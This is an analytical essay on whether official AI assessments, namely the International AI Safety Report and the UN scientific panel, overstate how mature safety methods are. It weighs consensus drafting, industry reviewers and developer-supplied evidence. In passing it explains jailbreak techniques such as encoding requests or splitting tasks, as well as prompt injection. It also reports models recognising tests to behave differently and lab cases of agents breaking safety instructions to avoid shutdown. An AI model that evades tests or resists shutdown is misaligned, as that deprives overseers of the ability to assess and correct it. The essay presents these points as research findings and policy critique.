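# Criticism of how official AI assessments describe the maturity of safety methods

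## What the official assessments are and what they say about safety methods

Official assessments of artificial intelligence are scientific reviews that governments or an international body commission to inform policy. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report and the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN panel. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired from the start, had an interim edition in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN panel, a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed, published its report in July 2026.

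Both groups describe what AI systems can do and what harm could follow. They also judge safety methods, which are techniques for making an AI system behave safely or for showing whether it does. Policymakers rely on these judgments because few of them can check the methods themselves. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

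Some critics think the official assessments make safety methods look better than they are. They blame drafting by consensus, the role of AI companies as reviewers and sources of evidence, or a framing that is too narrowly technical. Others find the assessments too pessimistic or too reliant on speculation. Much of this criticism concerns procedure or risk in general and doesn't name any safety method. This section therefore starts with who wrote the assessments, which methods they cover, and the exact wording of their judgments.

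### Who writes the assessments and who has the last word

The series goes back to November 2023, when governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report. The British government started the process and runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts and on evidence published before 5 December 2024. Two shorter updates followed later in 2025. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November and dealt with safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors, over 30 of them writers, and covers evidence up to December 2025.

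Governments can influence these texts but formally cannot veto them. About 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies) nominate an advisory panel whose members comment on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and the writers act on comments where they think it appropriate. The writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content, and the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it.

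According to a disclaimer in the 2025 edition, the report does not represent the views of its chair, Bengio, or of any single contributor. The contributors acknowledge that they disagree on questions small and large, and they make no policy recommendations. The report's assessment of a safety method is therefore a collective summary of research, and readers have to work out for themselves what it implies for policies such as licensing rules.

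The UN panel worked much faster and was set up by a different body, the General Assembly, which created it by resolution in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 for three-year terms. The members first met in March. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, they were ready to publish on 1 July, in time for a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the following week. They serve in a personal capacity and decide the report's content themselves. The report presents what they call a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The next annual report is due for a second dialogue in May 2027, according to the UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

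The two assessments share contributors. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four more of its members had already worked on the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir as senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's representative on the advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the report's February 2026 edition for several of its statements, including one on how far assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two assessments should therefore count for something, but for less than agreement between two groups that had worked independently.

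### The four families of safety method

The two groups of authors sort safety methods differently, and the categories overlap, but nearly all the methods they assess fall into four broad types: training a model to behave well, safeguards against misuse, interpretability, and testing.

A general-purpose model first learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, and at that stage it imitates whatever was in them. Developers then train it further to behave well. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that score highly. Its weakness is that the ratings measure approval, which is only a stand-in for quality. Bengio's team described a study in which training for human approval on especially hard questions left models no more accurate but made their mistakes harder for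 people to spot.

In a second technique, adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to withstand them. This requires specific examples of failure, so developers are always reacting to new attacks that others have invented. Developers can also try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but current "unlearning" methods tend to suppress the knowledge without removing it.

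**Safeguards against misuse.** A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some safeguards sit inside the model, like a trained habit of refusing to explain how to build a bomb (here this family overlaps with the previous one). Others sit around it, like filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back. Attackers try to get past both with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a refusal. They might put the request into Morse code, or split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker plants crafted input, for instance instructions hidden in a document that an AI agent will read. (An agent is a system that plans and acts on its own, using tools such as a web browser.)

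Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers combine them in layers, a strategy known as defence in depth. Suppose three filters each miss one attack in ten. If the filters fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If the same attacks fool every filter, one in ten still gets through. The benefit of layering therefore depends on how independently the layers fail, which researchers have to measure rather than assume.

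**Interpretability** research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. An automatic process produces those workings by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits the training data, so a developer cannot look up the reason for an answer the way a programmer can inspect lines of code. In one approach, researchers train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict the answer to a question like "Is this model being honest?"

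The two assessments differ on what counts as interpretability. The UN panel includes reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and calls this promising so long as the reasoning is faithful and legible. Bengio and colleagues classify it as monitoring, alongside filters. A verdict on "interpretability" can therefore cover one technique or two, and the evidence for each is different.

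**Testing.** Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses. "Uplift" studies compare what people can accomplish with and without a model's help, for example in a simulated cyberattack. All of these methods show only how a system behaved in the cases testers tried. Bugs often escape detection, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low. A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability may behave well in tests and differently in real use.

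### What maturity means

The maturity of a safety method is how far it has come from a laboratory result to reliable use with known failure rates.

In interpretability, for example, Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which researchers showed that tools for analysing a language model's internal computation could help evaluators identify harmful behaviours. This establishes that the tools can work on the models and behaviours the researchers picked. A regulator deciding whether to accept such an analysis as evidence of safety would also need to know what share of models with a hidden harmful tendency the tools would miss, what share of harmless models they would flag, and whether those rates would hold for a bigger model, one from another company, or one whose training happened to make the tendency harder to see. Bengio and colleagues give no such figures. They add that methods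 of this type are not common, and that nobody has shown them to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

A widely used method is not necessarily mature. Developers apply adversarial training to almost all leading models, but they cannot say how often a model trained this way will fail against a new attack. A method with a known failure rate may still be poor, but people can decide where it is good enough to use. For example, a filter that misses one request in fifty may be fine for keeping insults out of a chatbot but useless for keeping weapon designs away from a patient attacker.

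Progress is also different from maturity, because a method can improve every year and still be immature if it was poor enough to begin with or if nobody measures its failures in real use. Much of the wording below combines a statement about progress with one about maturity, and readers can come away with quite different impressions depending on which one they remember.

### The wording in dispute

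#### January 2025

Bengio's team credited developers with progress in training models to function more safely, but wrote in the executive summary that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The corresponding chapter has "actions" instead of "outputs". The two versions are close, but a written recipe for a poison is an output, whereas "actions" more naturally suggests an agent that does something in the world. Because both versions include the word "reliably", they are compatible with methods that work most of the time, and the team gave no threshold at which a method would count as reliable.

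In the other January sentence, Bengio's team wrote that in many cases even the best approaches to managing risk had serious limits, with "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" of the kind that other safety-critical fields can offer. Further on, they wrote that computer scientists could not give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y". They also described research towards such guarantees, in which a developer would specify the outcomes to avoid, build a model of the world that predicts what each possible action would lead to, and have a verifier check every action against the specification before the system takes it. Nobody had demonstrated a practically useful version for general-purpose AI.

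The January report rated the remaining two families of methods similarly low. It called interpretability techniques "severely limited", while noting some progress. It said that existing tests relied mainly on spot checks, often missed hazards, and could overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities.

#### November 2025

The update contains the most encouraging wording of the series. Bengio and colleagues wrote that combining safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages "strengthens overall protection against misuse and malfunction", but they did not quantify the gain. They also wrote that "methods for training models to resist malicious attacks continued to improve in 2025", citing a falling success rate for prompt injection. They described that rate as "falling slightly" in the body of the update but only as "declining over time" in the opening highlights.

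The next sentence of the highlights pulls the other way. Sophisticated attackers could still get past the safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. It helps to translate this into single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent (a crude assumption, since real attackers learn from their failures), then a 50% success rate over ten tries would correspond to about 7% per try:

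$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^{10} \approx 0.5$$

So a defence could stop about 93 out of 100 individual attempts and still lose to half of the attackers who keep trying. Such a defence could fairly be called strong or weak, depending on whether it is judged against a single attempt or a persistent attacker. The figures behind the trend came from AI developers, who had reported them for their own and other models shortly after release. Bengio wrote in the foreword that it was often uncertain how effective current measures were at preventing harm.

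#### February 2026

The second full edition's main judgment on safeguards is that technical safeguards "are improving but still show significant limitations." Bengio and colleagues explain that attacks meant to draw out harmful material had become harder, but users could sometimes still obtain it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

This reads as more favourable than the January 2025 wording. The two are consistent, because a safeguard can improve for a year and still be unreliable, but the emphasis has shifted from a flat "no current method" to "improving but". The caption to a diagram of layered defences changed in a similar but smaller way between November and February, from saying that current techniques "are all flawed" to saying that they "have flaws". It is unclear whether this change matters. It could be ordinary copy-editing, and the rest of the caption, on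 how layering can offer much stronger protection, stayed the same.

The February report said that safeguards were improving but that testing had become less reliable. It listed among the main developments of the year that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", because models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also described an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". A reader who takes away only the sentence about improving safeguards misses the report's view that one of the main ways of finding out whether a model is safe had got worse.

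About interpretability they were cautious. It had seen little use in production systems, and experts disagreed significantly over its promise.

#### July 2026

The first of the UN panel's two sentences about agents and control is "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel adds that evidence is accumulating of agents that already do so, and mentions laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The statement about guarantees is weak on its own, because it would also be true of an agent that disobeyed once in a million tasks. The evidence of actual violations makes the claim stronger, though the panel does not say how frequent they are.

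The second sentence, also from the executive summary, is stronger: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Later, in its findings on governance, the report says the same methods "remain underdeveloped". This is a weaker claim, since it implies that early forms of the methods exist and might mature, rather than that the methods are absent. The only reference attached to the later version is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three co-authors about AI systems that would accept correction and shutdown. A theoretical paper of that age can show that the problem is old and difficult, but not how well control methods work on the agents of 2026. The panel's support for the claim is therefore thin here, though the claim may still be true.

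Readers have to infer the panel's position on interpretability from separate statements. The panel describes interpretability methods as increasingly important for finding hidden dangerous behaviour, and it lists "mature interpretability tools" among the developments it expects in the medium term, which implies that the tools are not mature now.

The report's public summary makes a broader claim than either of the two sentences on control. The central warning on the web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". This claim is about relative speed, so it could be true even if every safeguard were improving quickly. Evidence that safeguards have improved does not refute it unless it also shows how fast capabilities grew over the same period.

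## The objection that consensus softens findings

Consensus softening is the weakening or blurring of a finding so that all the authors can accept it. Suppose half of a drafting group wants to write that a safeguard fails against determined attackers, and the other half wants to write that it stops most attacks. They could print both statements with the evidence for each, but agreeing that the safeguard "has limitations" takes less space and work. That sentence is true, and everyone can sign it without giving up a belief. But a policymaker can't tell from it whether the wording is weak because the evidence is thin or because the authors had good evidence and interpreted it differently. In the first case the policymaker should probably fund more research, and in the second ask to hear the competing arguments.

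### The complaint against the UN panel

A week after the UN panel published its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that it presented a "smoothed broad consensus" with a general disclaimer attached (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The panel's stated mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. The researchers argue that forty experts from many disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of the value of such a body lies in showing where. They say the panel did not explain how it settles the content when members disagree, or what happens to minority positions. They also want it to use calibrated language, meaning uncertainty words tied to stated levels of probability or confidence. Their other complaints, including one about the panel's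 use of evidence from AI developers, don't depend on this one.

Tucker and colleagues do not name any safety method or claim that the panel made interpretability, filters or red-teaming look better than they are. Applying their objection to those methods therefore extends their argument.

The critics misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that every member dissents from something. The UN panel wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", which would be true even if all forty agreed on everything. The panel also gave itself the duty to record disagreement. In the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments asked for assessments of existing research and did not mention disagreement. The criticism still applies, but as a complaint that the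 panel fell short of its own description of its job.

Dignum sat on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses. That body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, has an almost identical disclaimer. The disclaimer looks like standard UN text, so in any case it is weak evidence of how either group handled its disputes.

"Smoothed" is also too strong a word for the report as a whole. On economics, the UN panel included figures that show the extent of disagreement. In its lowest forecasts, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one full-automation scenario output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel also cited both a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in AI-exposed jobs and Danish data that show almost no effect.

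The panel gave no comparable range for any safety method. It listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and none of them is a technical safety method (the closest is the effectiveness of governance instruments). It gave conditional praise to reading a model's chain of thought, but did not say how likely the conditions are to hold or whether members differed about it. So the objection seems to fit the panel's treatment of safety methods better than it fits the rest of the report.

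### Forty experts and one sentence

An invented example shows what a sentence of this kind can hide. Forty experts each estimate the chance that some safety method will become reliable within five years. Ten of them say 60%, twenty say 30% and ten say 5%. The mean is about 31%:

$$\frac{10 \times 60\% + 20 \times 30\% + 10 \times 5\%}{40} = 31.25\%$$

All forty can sign the statement that the method is "promising but limited". The ten optimists think it will probably work but know that it doesn't yet. The ten pessimists can accept "promising" because the method has done well in a laboratory.

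The most optimistic experts think success is twelve times as likely as the most pessimistic do, but the sentence omits this disagreement. A regulator would want to know the reason for it. Perhaps the pessimists have tried the method on larger models and seen it fail, or perhaps the optimists have seen unpublished results. The same sentence would also describe a panel whose members all said 31%, or all said 10%, and so had no such disagreement to investigate.

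The loss of information need not favour optimism. Readers will be too hopeful about this method if they take "promising but limited" to mean roughly even odds, and too gloomy if they take it to mean one chance in ten. Whether the phrase overstates or understates the method's prospects also depends on whether the optimists or the pessimists turn out to be right. Critics who believe that official assessments overrate safety methods therefore need a further argument to show that softening tends to favour optimism.

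Calibrated language would restore some of the information lost in consensus wording. The experts could have written that the method is unlikely to become reliable within five years, with a probability of about 30% and individual estimates from 5% to 60%. People could later score that forecast against what happened.

### The climate precedent

Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Governments first help define the questions. Scientists in working groups then write long reports from the peer-reviewed literature, and governments review the drafts. Finally, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Most officials read this part, so it is an obvious place for a government that dislikes a finding to press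 for gentler wording.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which came out of a workshop of AI and international relations experts, mentions an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The paper does not assess the accusation.

Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether states can filter the UN panel's work in a similar way, since governments appointed the members and the report fed into a diplomatic meeting. But the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

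The negotiating history supports the same conclusion. Oweke, who wrote *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Governments also failed to agree on operating principles and adopted a vague resolution. The panel's chairs have to write their own rules, whereas a plenary of all member states sets the IPCC's. Oweke's account largely answers the worry about state influence and supports the complaint about missing procedures.

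#### Softening without governments

The better-documented part of the climate precedent concerns scientists themselves, not governments. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) suggest that scientists need more evidence to accept an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one, because their profession values restraint and punishes exaggeration. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Other researchers had already noted that consensus procedures tend to hide extreme outcomes and outlying views. Brysse and colleagues add that the effect is lopsided because the dramatic outcomes are the ones left out.

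Brysse and colleagues begin with earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with what later happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. But one of the studies found that the first IPCC report had predicted more warming than occurred, and that sea level had risen by less than the report's median forecast. The errors that Brysse and colleagues found in the later reports were mostly underestimates.

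They also interviewed ozone and Antarctic scientists between 2008 and 2011, including Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. Shanklin thought scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those they put in the report. An episode from 1992 suggests why scientists might hold back. NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused them of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell".

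The most detailed case is the treatment of ice sheets in the IPCC's 2007 report. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models had indicated, so the authors no longer trusted the models on this point. They could have used the models with caveats, printed several rough estimates side by side, or described their sea-level figure as a probable lower bound. Instead, they left out any future acceleration in ice flow and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a note on what it omitted. Some individual scientists soon produced estimates as high as two metres. In interviews, several authors defended the choice as the best judgment possible with the information they had.

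This evidence gives stronger support to the claim that IPCC projections tended to be too low than to any particular explanation of why. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they had few cases and that other explanations were possible, such as the climate system responding in ways that make any projection lag behind it. On the ice sheets, they also conceded that only time would show whether the 2007 range was too low. Some of the comparisons also share data.

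### From climate to safety methods

The main defense of the International AI Safety Report is that no government approves its text line by line. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers and their chair have the final say, and that the government-nominated advisers only comment. For example, according to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative found the tone of the 2024 interim edition "excessively negative" and published a brief dissent. At the IPCC, a government with the same complaint could have held out for different wording in the summary.

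Keeping governments out of the report is a good answer to the worry about political filtering, but a much weaker one to Brysse and colleagues. The scientists who wrote the 2007 report made the choice about ice sheets themselves, and more than 100 AI experts can bring the same professional caution to a report without government involvement. The chair's final say may help, because a chair who can settle disputes doesn't need wording that everyone will accept, but it also gives the chair's own opinions more influence.

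The other reply is that the International AI Safety Report openly acknowledges disagreement. A general statement that contributors disagree is of little use, since it doesn't tell readers which sentences are in dispute. The February 2026 edition does better on interpretability, noting that experts differed significantly over its promise. That statement about a safety method is close to what Tucker and colleagues ask of the UN panel. It would be more useful if it also indicated how many experts held each view and why.

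Even if AI assessments have the habit that Brysse and colleagues describe, its effect on how they describe safety methods is hard to predict. In climate science the dramatic conclusion is nearly always that things are worse, but conclusions about safety methods can be dramatic in either direction. Authors who avoid writing "This safeguard does not work" will make the safeguard look better than it is, and authors who want very strong evidence before writing "This technique can detect a deceptive model" will make the technique look worse than it is. Avoiding drama would then produce many middling descriptions, some too generous and some too harsh.

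Some of the UN panel's wording is strong. The panel lists several "unsolved problems": making sure agents behave as intended, do not deceive evaluators and stay controllable as they become more capable. The executive summary also describes control methods as "lacking", which is stronger than the chapter's "underdeveloped". If negotiation had softened this finding for the summary, the summary should have the weaker wording. This is only one pair of sentences, though, and different people may have drafted them.

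### Evidence from inside the process

The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair. On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the report's publication, Ressa told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Ressa concluded that governments should treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

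Ressa's account counts for more than an outsider's suspicion, because Ressa was there and had no obvious reason to play down the panel's work. Calling the report a floor of concern also means that at least some members were more worried than the text suggests. But Ressa was urging governments to act, and describing the report as a minimum helps with that. In the same speech, Ressa said that members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines on the overwhelming majority of issues, and did not identify any finding, on safety methods or anything else, that negotiation had weakened.

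Bengio, the other co-chair, then described the drafting process. Seven thematic working groups wrote the material, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. Dissenting members therefore had many chances to object, but Bengio did not describe any rule for handling objections that failed to persuade the others. Tucker and colleagues pointed out this gap a few weeks later.

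Bengio's remarks outside the reports may also be evidence of softening. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the February 2026 edition, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. That sounds blunter than the report's assessment that safeguards are improving but limited. But Bengio was comparing the pace of AI with the pace of risk management, while the report describes the current state of safeguards, so both can be accurate. He is also only one contributor, and the other hundred might not have written anything as blunt.

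Showing that consensus softened a finding about a safety method would require an earlier draft with stronger wording, or an account from a writer who saw the wording change and knew why. Neither Tucker and colleagues nor Ressa provides such evidence. The mechanism is plausible, and a co-chair has confirmed it in general terms, but none of the sources cited here documents it for safety methods.

### Ways to record disagreement

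Assessors could reduce the risk without waiting for that evidence. Before governments created the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested several ways to do this in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The expert committee would follow a norm of including all credible positions on an issue, partly to show readers how uncertain it is. The committee would approve its working groups' reports by a two-thirds majority but would still need consensus for the annual report. A council of 40 member states would then approve the annual report, also by two thirds if consensus failed, and any state could add a dissenting footnote.

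Under a two-thirds rule, the forty experts in the example above would need 27 votes to adopt a sentence. "This method will probably not become reliable within five years" would get 30, from the twenty experts who put the chance at 30% and the ten who put it at 5%. It would pass, and the ten optimists could explain in a footnote why they disagreed. Readers would learn the majority view, the size of the minority and its reasons, none of which "promising but limited" conveys.

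Morse and colleagues also propose letting the council change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote, to encourage governments to accept it. The drawback is that governments would gain a power over the text that they do not have over either of the current AI assessments.

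## The objection that industry shapes the evidence

AI companies have a stake in how official assessments describe safety methods. Their employees review drafts of the International AI Safety Report and sit on the UN panel. Some of their investors allegedly have ties to the panel, and the companies produce much of the evidence that the report and the panel summarise. Nobody appears to have traced a sentence about a safety method to pressure from a company. Critics have shown only that companies had opportunities to influence the assessments, so it matters how large each opportunity was and how a company would have wanted to change the descriptions.

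### Company reviewers

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first full edition, states, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." In the next two sentences, officials mention "valuable input" from industry leaders and add that the chair and writers included feedback "where needed". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because any feedback the writers included influenced the content. In his foreword, Bengio also thanked industry and civil society reviewers for making the report more comprehensive. The government probably meant that companies did not control the text, which is easier to defend.

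The 2025 edition lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, along with 19 civil society organisations. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies, including OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list, and 30 civil society organisations. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, so the two groups are not strictly separate. By 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all comment on a draft that assessed their own safeguards.

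Company reviewers could comment but could not insist on changes, because the chair had the final say. The rules for the interim and first full editions, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), allowed government-nominated advisers to have an unresolved disagreement recorded in a footnote or appendix. The rules don't mention company reviewers, who therefore had no vote and no right to a published dissent.

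Suppose a draft says that a company's filter fails against persistent attackers. The company's reviewer could send a newer test result, point out that the researchers tested an outdated version, or argue that the wording is too harsh. The newer result or the correction would make the report more accurate. Critics worry about the argument over wording, which might succeed because the company knows its product better than the writers do. Readers can't tell how often any of this happened, because the published lists name the reviewing organisations but don't show what each asked for. Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticised the UN panel in July 2026, want that panel to publish its responses to expert feedback. If the International AI Safety Report did the same, that would largely settle how often reviewers made such requests.

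The 2025 advisory panel also included a company employee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, whom Japan nominated. As a panel member, he could have a dissent recorded, which the company reviewers could not. No writer of either edition listed a major AI developer as an employer. That is partly reassuring, but the 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, and a university affiliation doesn't reveal research grants, consulting fees or shares.

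### Company employees on the UN panel

The UN panel's authors include people from AI companies. Six of its 40 members work for companies that develop or sell AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse heads a Microsoft lab in Kenya. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and Román Orús is chief science officer of Multiverse Computing, which he co-founded. A few other members have founded AI or cloud businesses, including Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. No member's entry mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

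An author has much more influence than a reviewer, particularly in a group that drafts by consensus. Nickel researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta. His expertise is useful on a panel that judges safety methods, but his employer has products to defend in that field. It would be hard to find experts without such a commercial interest, because so much of the research on the newest models happens inside companies.

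The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise. The expert committee would consult separate advisory councils for industry and civil society, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. The UN panel has six company employees and seven working groups, so it would meet that cap unless four or more of those employees joined the same group.

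The UN relies on disclosure instead of a cap. It says members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and it presents this as a safeguard of impartiality. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the July report included no declarations of individual members' interests. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and with the IPCC, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the UN panel to publish its declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. Governments could have required something similar from the start. Oweke notes that the rules member states set for the IPCC also cover conflicts of interest.

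Still, if the six company employees tried to protect their employers, they had little success. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of their closed models as "currently insufficient". It also states that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Both findings are awkward for large AI companies. An earlier draft may have been harsher, but nobody has produced one.

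### Funders

The UN panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. They object that the panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions, or separate money from help in kind. They also propose pooling contributions so that no government's support corresponds to a particular piece of work. But they write that the missing information is "not evidence of capture", meaning evidence that the panel has come to serve the interests it is supposed to assess. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has itself received grants from the Omidyar Network. The money evidently didn't stop it from publishing criticism of another body with Omidyar support.)

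In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published in September by the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement is damaging for a body whose main asset is its independence, and it strengthens the case for published declarations. But it establishes only a possible motive. To show that the motive led to a misleading sentence about, say, interpretability, a critic would have to show that someone with a conflict of interest worked on the passage and that the wording moved in the donor's favour. It also isn't obvious which wording a donor would favour. An investor in an AI company gains if its safeguards look reliable, but some investors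 may also fund research on AI risk, which is easier to justify if safeguards look weak.

The International AI Safety Report depends on the British government for its secretariat, so private donors are less of a concern. But governments also have economic hopes for AI. In a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, British and French ministers wrote of AI's "extraordinary opportunities", starting with economic growth.

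### Evidence that developers produce

Even independent writers will give a skewed account if the literature they summarise is skewed. Suppose a company tests its new filter against five sets of attacks, which succeed 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 38% of the time, and publishes only the three lowest figures. An assessor who accurately summarises the published results will report an average success rate of 4%, when the average across all five sets is 14%. A conflict-of-interest committee would find nothing wrong, because nobody falsified a number or put pressure on a writer.

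The UN panel describes conditions under which industry could shape the evidence. Companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess to common standards. Interpretability has a similar problem, because outsiders can check a closed model with a classifier that reads its internal activity only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

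Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of ignoring its own warning that developers' self-assessment is a structural weakness. They argue that the panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling. They think the panel should explain how it corrects for this weakness before it uses the results. That demand seems right, but their term for the wider group of sources, "developer-adjacent", is imprecise and could cover almost anyone who tests commercial models. The panel adapted its chart of benchmark scores from data compiled by Epoch AI, which is a research group and not a developer.

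#### The box on cyber capabilities

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer gives a more specific example in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on his blog, flyingpenguin. The UN panel's report has a two-page box on dangerous cyber capabilities, which includes claims about Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Ottenheimer counted three sources behind those claims: a page by Anthropic's red team, Anthropic's announcement of a partner programme called Glasswing, and a Mozilla blog post by a participant in that programme. He proposes that UN assessments should not include any capability claim on a vendor's word alone.

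Ottenheimer also complains that the panel left out contrary evidence. In April the security firm AISLE reported that it had reproduced Anthropic's showcase discoveries with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of them worked out the full attack on a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system at very low cost. The reproduction is evidence against the idea that only the most advanced models can do such work, and the panel should have mentioned it. But Ottenheimer goes too far in considering the panel's account of this flaw "disproven". The reproduction doesn't show that people knew about the flaw before Anthropic's model found it, and finding an unknown bug is harder than reproducing a known one.

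Ottenheimer's example concerns overstated capability, not overstated safety. If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos can do, readers of the box will think AI is more dangerous than it is, and probably that existing safeguards are less adequate. That would be a reason to distrust the panel's sourcing, but it doesn't support the view that official assessments overstate the maturity of safety methods.

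The same sources do appear in two passages on safeguards, going by Ottenheimer's reference numbers. The panel cites the two Anthropic pages for its statement that developers set risk thresholds without external verification, which doesn't make Anthropic look good. It cites the Glasswing announcement and the Mozilla post when describing a safety gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers can monitor for misuse. A company that sells closed models benefits from that comparison. But the gap exists mainly because developers can't monitor copies of a model running on other people's computers, which is true regardless of what Anthropic says.

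#### Why assessors use this evidence anyway

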